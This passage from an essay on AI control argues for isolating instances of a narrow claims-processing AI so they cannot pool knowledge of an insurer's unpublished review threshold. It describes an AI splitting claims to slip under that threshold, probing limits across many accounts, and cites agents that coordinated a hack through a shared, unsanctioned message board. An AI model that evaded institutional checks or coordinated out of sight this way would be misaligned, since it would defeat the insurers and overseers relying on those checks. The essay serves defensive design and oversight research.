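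Brewer and Nash's rule on writing addresses the same indirect route. A training run reads every customer's records and then writes to weights that every instance uses. Their rule would bar a process that had read the confidential records of two clinics from writing to a model that serves either clinic. An operator could comply by keeping task records out of training or by training a separate model for each customer on that customer's records alone. The rule would again exempt sanitised records, so an operator who wanted to protect the insurer would need a stricter one.

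People can also carry information between customers. Goguen and Meseguer designed their approach to cover systems that are partly or even entirely manual. If an analyst reads about clinic A's refusals and adds a line to every instance's instructions, clinic A has interfered with clinic B, even though the software kept their memories separate. Isolation therefore has to cover the analyst's work as well as the training pipeline.

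The outside world is harder to include. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can presumably get information outside the system, but did not try to describe how. Their test removes A's inputs and leaves B's unchanged, although B's inputs may depend on what A did. If clinic A's instance attaches a note to a patient's file in the insurer's portal, clinic B's instance may later read it there. The test would treat the note as one of B's ordinary inputs and find no interference. To detect this route, a tester has to include the portal in the system, so that deleting A's actions also deletes the note.

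No operator can remove every influence of this kind. If clinic A files 500 claims in a day, the insurer's reviewers may fall behind and clinic B may wait longer for payment, but the delay reveals very little about clinic A. Places where one instance can leave a detailed message for another are a greater problem, especially if the operator doesn't know that both can reach them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

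To establish that instances are isolated, an operator has to test them with the same tools, accounts and network access they will have in use. Checking only the memory settings isn't enough. For each route, the table lists the loosest level of isolation that closes it and any further restrictions needed.

| Route | Level of isolation that closes it | Further restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or instructions that pass between customers | Customer | Apply the separation to summaries and derived rules too |
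| Memory shared by one customer's instances | Instance | Keep each instance from searching the others' records |
| Long service by one instance to a large customer | Task | Limit each task to the records it needs |
| Chosen tests spread over several tasks | Task | Keep earlier answers out of later tasks |
| Chosen tests within one task | None | Limit the number and choice of questions |
| Knowledge already in the weights | None | Control what developers teach the model |
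| Later retraining on everyone's logs | Customer, if it also covers training | Exclude the logs or train a separate model for each customer |
| Shared outside environments | Customer, if it also covers those environments; instance, if one customer's instances must stay apart too | Remove or separate places where one instance can write and another can read |

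## Should a domain-restricted system be denied a pooled view of institutions?

An operator who closed every one of these routes would have a claims system that learns little about an insurer beyond what the task in hand requires. The case for going to this trouble has four premises:

1. To act effectively in the world, a system needs institutional knowledge.
2. A domain-restricted system is safer partly because it lacks that knowledge.
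3. Pooled feedback can supply the knowledge after deployment.
4. Isolation prevents much of this at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that designers should isolate the instances of such systems. The first premise is in tension with the last, because withholding institutional knowledge that a system needs to act effectively should make it worse at its job. The argument therefore works only if the knowledge the job requires differs from the knowledge that would help a system get around an institution's checks. In the claims example, the system needs to know that a scan requires a referral letter, but not the amount above which a person reviews the claim. Other facts are harder to sort. A clinic that knows the insurer's reviewers fall behind every December could use that fact to plan its cash or to time a doubtful claim.

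### Does effective action require institutional knowledge?

In a report on how companies use its models, Anthropic suggests that some firms may have to spend heavily on drawing out contextual information before they can use AI well in complex domains. The PolicyBank experiments also suggest that agents need context beyond a written policy, since agents that trusted the policy almost never succeeded where it was misleading.

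Without a pooled view, a system has to search for the insurer's limit, which takes time and leaves evidence. A critic can reply that a capable system would soon find the limit anyway, since an instance that can choose its questions needs only about a dozen, which would delay it by an afternoon. But twelve enquiries about the same treatment at twelve different prices would look odd to the insurer, and the operator can cap the number of enquiries. A system that already knows the limit doesn't have to ask, and its first claim for $4,900 looks like any other.

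A weaker version of the premise holds. Knowledge of institutions makes effective action easier to take and harder to notice, though it isn't strictly necessary. Some systems, such as theorem provers, need hardly any of this knowledge because no institution decides whether their work succeeds.

### Limiting the task or limiting the knowledge

Suppose the operator rewards the claims system for getting claims paid quickly. If the system has learned about the $5,000 limit, it can file a $9,000 treatment as two $4,500 claims and avoid the review, even without a hostile purpose. A system that hasn't learned about the limit may still split a claim now and then, but it has no reason to split it at that point. Drexler's 2015 proposal to control what each specialist system learns relied on the same idea, that a specific plan requires specific knowledge.

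Four years later, Drexler argued that limiting a system's task need not mean limiting what it knows about the world. Section 21 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute uses machine translation as an example. A good translator needs to know about history, sport, chemistry and human motives, and developers train translation systems on enormous collections of general text. Yet the system has one well-bounded task, turning one string of text into another, and more knowledge improves the translation without widening that task.

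Drexler also doubted that developers would draw sharp lines between fields of knowledge. A module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from training on mathematics, so the most efficient divisions between specialists are soft and not designed as safety barriers. Broad knowledge might even make systems safer, because a model that has read widely about how people judge one another's actions could help predict which plans humans would approve of. He conceded that tight bounds on knowledge could restrict what a system can do, and that dividing a broad task among restricted components could help with safety.

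The translation example only partly applies to claims. The source text determines what a good translation is, and the work can be finished without a response from an outside organisation. A claim succeeds only if the insurer pays it, so knowledge of the insurer's habits is directly relevant to the reward. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warned that broad understanding of people could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint. A claims system with a fixed list of permitted actions is far from that extreme, but closer to it than a translator is.

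Section 20 of the 2019 report supports isolation for a different reason. In it, Drexler asks how people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems that might collude to deceive them. He considers it natural to run fixed copies without memory on many separate problems, giving each copy the information its problem requires but not details of its general circumstances. Systems that know little about their situation would find it harder to coordinate a deception.

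Together, the two sections suggest leaving broad knowledge in the model and withholding particular circumstances from each instance. This would suit the claims system. If it understands why insurers review large claims, it can recognise that splitting a claim would defeat the purpose. Knowing the exact review threshold adds nothing to that understanding and makes the evasion possible. The second premise is therefore more convincing if it refers to knowledge of the particular institutions a system deals with, rather than of institutions in general.

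A security engineer might object that a good check should work even when people know about it, and that the insurer should review claims at random. Random selection helps, because people who know the rule can't predict which claim the insurer will pick. But a system that learned the insurer audits only one claim in a thousand could still infer that a false claim is unlikely to be caught. The operator of the claims system also can't redesign the insurer's checks.

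### What a web-trained model already knows

A sceptic may doubt that pooled feedback would add much, because a model trained on web text already contains general information about how insurance offices work, including that many review large claims by hand.

Pooled feedback adds knowledge that is local, current and unpublished. A model's web training data may show that insurers have review limits, but it can't show that a particular insurer's limit is $5,000, or that it fell to $4,000 last week, if nobody has written those figures down.

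A designer might also try to remove the general knowledge by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents by searching for terms on a blocklist, and in one version they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents again. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of documents.

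The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each answer separately. Their other abilities showed no measurable loss. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training.

Later research has found that more precise filters work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. After training on the filtered text, its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical writing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model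 size, although all the models were small by current standards. *DETER*, a 2026 study that tries to improve on filtering, still uses filtering as its main baseline.

None of these studies tried to remove knowledge of how organisations work. That would probably be harder, because medicine has its own vocabulary, while deadlines, approvals and lost forms turn up in novels, news reports and letters of complaint. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents.

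A filter that catches nearly everything it targets also removes a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier developed by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for broad tendencies such as rudeness. A filter could probably remove the insurer's limit if only a few web pages mention it, but the general habits of offices are too widespread to filter out.

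### Putting the answer in front of an ignorant model

The third premise would hold even if filtering were perfect, because a model can use information it receives at run time. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models had no stored knowledge of the subject, but they performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

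A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, uses additional training to scramble a finished model's internal processing of a topic. Models with this training resisted answering even when the prompt contained the abstract, but no model withstood both further training on biothreat text and an abstract in the prompt. A claims system couldn't easily use circuit breaking to block institutional knowledge, because it has to read refusal letters to do its job.

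Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their alternative to filtering, which gathers knowledge of a topic in a small set of weights that the developer then deletes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that retrieval tools limit the guarantees training can provide.

A shared memory is one such tool. If a distillation job has written "this insurer reviews claims above $5,000" into the store, an instance that retrieves the line is in the same position as the filtered model with the abstract. The comparison is weaker if the store holds raw claims instead, because the model would have to infer the threshold itself, which the biology test didn't examine.

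In another respect, pooled feedback matters more than the abstracts did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when a person could easily find the same information with a search tool. But nobody can find an unpublished limit by searching the web, and a pool of claims may be the only place outside the insurer where anyone could learn it.

Designers can also grant and withdraw run-time information more easily than knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could open a database of sensitive knowledge to trusted users only. A billing company could similarly give an instance only the two or three insurer rules its current task requires. But this control achieves nothing if every instance can also search a store of everybody's claims.

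### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of denying a system the pooled view is worse performance. In the ShareMem experiments, sharing raised success on web tasks by a few percentage points, and the gain disappeared once users had their own experience of the same site. Isolation should therefore reduce performance most when a clinic is new to an insurer or faces a situation it rarely sees.

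Denying the system a pooled view also means that instances repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose each of the thousand clinics files four scan claims a year, and the insurer starts refusing scans without a referral letter. Each refusal takes nine days to arrive. With a shared memory, the fleet files about 100 claims without the letter before the first refusal arrives, and every instance can then correct its claims. If the operator isolates customers, each clinic has to learn from its own refusal, and the insurer refuses about 1,100 claims in total. If every task starts afresh, no instance learns, and the insurer refuses all 4,000 scan claims every year.

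An analyst can prevent most of that loss by reviewing the refusals once a week and adding the letter to every instance's instructions. This keeps the total below 200, even with task isolation. athenahealth's analysts used to work in much this way. The added line breaks strict isolation, because one clinic's refusal has changed what other clinics' instances do. But it shares only a single rule that a person has read and judged necessary for the job, not the thousands of records behind it.

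Rare problems are harder to correct this way because an analyst may not recognise one in time. The delay may be tolerable when it costs money but intolerable when it endangers a patient.

Isolation also hides misuse that is spread across many accounts. If forty clinics each bill the same patient for the same knee scan, each instance sees one ordinary claim. Someone could also use the fleet to search for the insurer's limit by asking one question through each of a dozen accounts. Nothing within a single account would look wrong, so a person or a system has to see the accounts together.

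### Clio and the overseers' view

Anthropic built such a view for its own staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a Claude model reads a large sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted help with. Software then clusters similar answers, and a model titles and summarizes each cluster. Analysts browse the clusters on a map or in a hierarchy, without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system reconstructed the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At the same price per record, a year of the clinics' claims would cost about $6.

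Clio protects privacy in several layers. The model leaves private details out of its answers and summaries, the software drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster that still seems to contain private information. The definition of private information covers small organisations as well as people.

For safety work, Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Using this version, Anthropic found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and an isolated instance could not have noticed the pattern. An investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

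Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a privacy-preserving study of its coding agent, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations but received only the clusters and counts.

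These tools suggest a compromise in which overseers may pool experience but the system may not. Drexler's 2019 report supports pooling by overseers, since it lists large-scale aggregation of experience and supervision among the ways to help people guide AI. Under this compromise, overseers could still detect coordinated misuse and repeated mistakes, and the operator could check whether isolation is working. If instances at unrelated clinics all begin to file claims for $4,900, information is probably reaching them through a channel that was left open by mistake.

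One difficulty is that an AI model produces the overseers' view. While it summarises the clusters, that model has access to patterns across customers, which the compromise denies to the claims system. The operator would have to give the model no lasting memory and no tools for acting outside the analysis, and send its output only to people. If the summaries went into a folder that claims instances can search, the claims system would have access to those patterns too.

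Overseers can also be misled. People who use Anthropic Insights for research can't check a cluster against the conversations, so errors are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong. The tool also misses rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't reliably find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

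The compromise does little for the insurer, whose limit is now visible to the billing company's analysts instead of its software. This may be acceptable if the aim is to keep an AI system narrow, but protecting the insurer's secrets requires limits on overseers too. The appendix offers a starting point, because its list of harms includes linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity. An insurer's unpublished limit seems to fit that description, even though the insurer is not a customer.

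Privacy researchers have begun to test such protections. *CLIOPATRA* is a 2026 study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries. For the pilot, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. But the team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. Summaries of insurance claims could identify an insurer in the same way if they repeated phrases from its forms.

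The pilot excluded business and API customers, who build their own software on Anthropic's models. A claims fleet would normally be run by such a customer. Safety teams do run Clio on some API traffic, but the published results provide little evidence of how well a pooled view works for fleets of business agents.

### When the overseers' findings return to training

The separation between overseers and system also depends on what the overseers do with their findings. In an interview quoted in Willison's 2024 blog post *Clio*, Clio's developers said they look for topics on which Claude refuses too many harmless requests. They then hire people to write new training examples on those topics and have models generate more. Users' conversations stay out of the training data. Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 people, and says the findings help shape how it builds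 Claude.

Training on invented examples protects users' privacy, but it can still teach a model about institutions. Suppose the overseers notice that claims above $5,000 wait three weeks, and that extra documents shorten the wait. They commission invented examples in which the system attaches those documents to every claim above $5,000. No real claim enters the training data, but the next model still learns the $5,000 threshold. The examples don't need to state it, since the models in *Connecting the Dots* inferred facts that appeared in none of their examples.

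The overseers could screen each finding by adapting the isolation test and asking whether they would make the same change if the insurer's limit were $4,000. If so, the change carries no information about the limit. A correction that stops the system from refusing to discuss common medicines passes, and the examples with extra documents fail. The instruction about referral letters also passes, but it reveals a different fact about the insurer, and the overseers would have to decide openly that the job requires that fact.

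Results can also influence a system even when nobody writes examples. Suppose the operator trains eight versions of the model and releases the one that gets the most claims paid. A choice among eight can carry at most log₂ 8, or three, bits of information about the claims, however many there are. Singling out one of 19 possible limits takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, bits, so two choices could in principle be enough. In practice the versions would differ in many other ways, and the signal would be much weaker. But a company that releases a new version every five hours makes about 1,750 choices a year, and each favours whatever works on the institutions in the records.

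An operator who wants to keep the system narrow should therefore choose versions by a measure that doesn't depend on those institutions' habits. For example, it could score how accurately a claim describes the treatment and ignore how fast the insurer pays. This gives up some performance and requires people to define good work themselves instead of inferring it from payments.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

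The argument for denying a system a pooled view is strong when the system's success depends on decisions by outside institutions, many of its customers deal with the same few institutions, and those institutions rely on unpublished checks. Systems that handle insurance claims, loan applications, tax returns or bids for public contracts fit this description. Such a system has a reason to use what it learns about the checks, and it would learn much more about them from pooled records than from one customer's. Isolation mostly costs money, and overseers can recover a good part of that money by passing on individual rules.

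The case for denying a pooled view is weak for tasks such as translation, where no institution's response determines whether the work is good. It is also weak where the rules are public. If an insurer printed its limit on the claim form, hiding other clinics' claims would not stop the system from learning the limit, though the insurer's other habits might still be worth keeping out of the system.

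Isolating customers achieves little when one customer, such as a large hospital group, files as many claims as a whole fleet. The group may also have good reasons to want its instances to learn. A general assistant that can search the web and run its own tests is also a poor candidate for isolation. Isolation would still prevent some learning about particular institutions, but the assistant is not narrow in the sense that the second premise requires.

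Medicine is the hardest case, because a pooled view may save lives. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 100,000, a single clinic may never see a second case, and a week's delay while an analyst reads the reports could do serious harm. The fleet needs to share knowledge about patients' bodies here, but it can leave out how insurers and hospitals handle paperwork. A designer could let reports of reactions pass quickly between clinics while keeping each clinic's billing records separate. Someone would need to check this division, because a report that identifies which hospital noticed the reaction late also contains information about the hospital.

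The effect of isolation by customer also depends on the model's ability. A weak model may not find the limit even in 12,000 claims, so isolating it prevents little. If a strong model guesses that the limit is a round number, it can usually find it from a few years of one clinic's records. For a fact this simple, isolation delays a strong model, which is useful if the insurer changes the limit before the model has enough records to find it.
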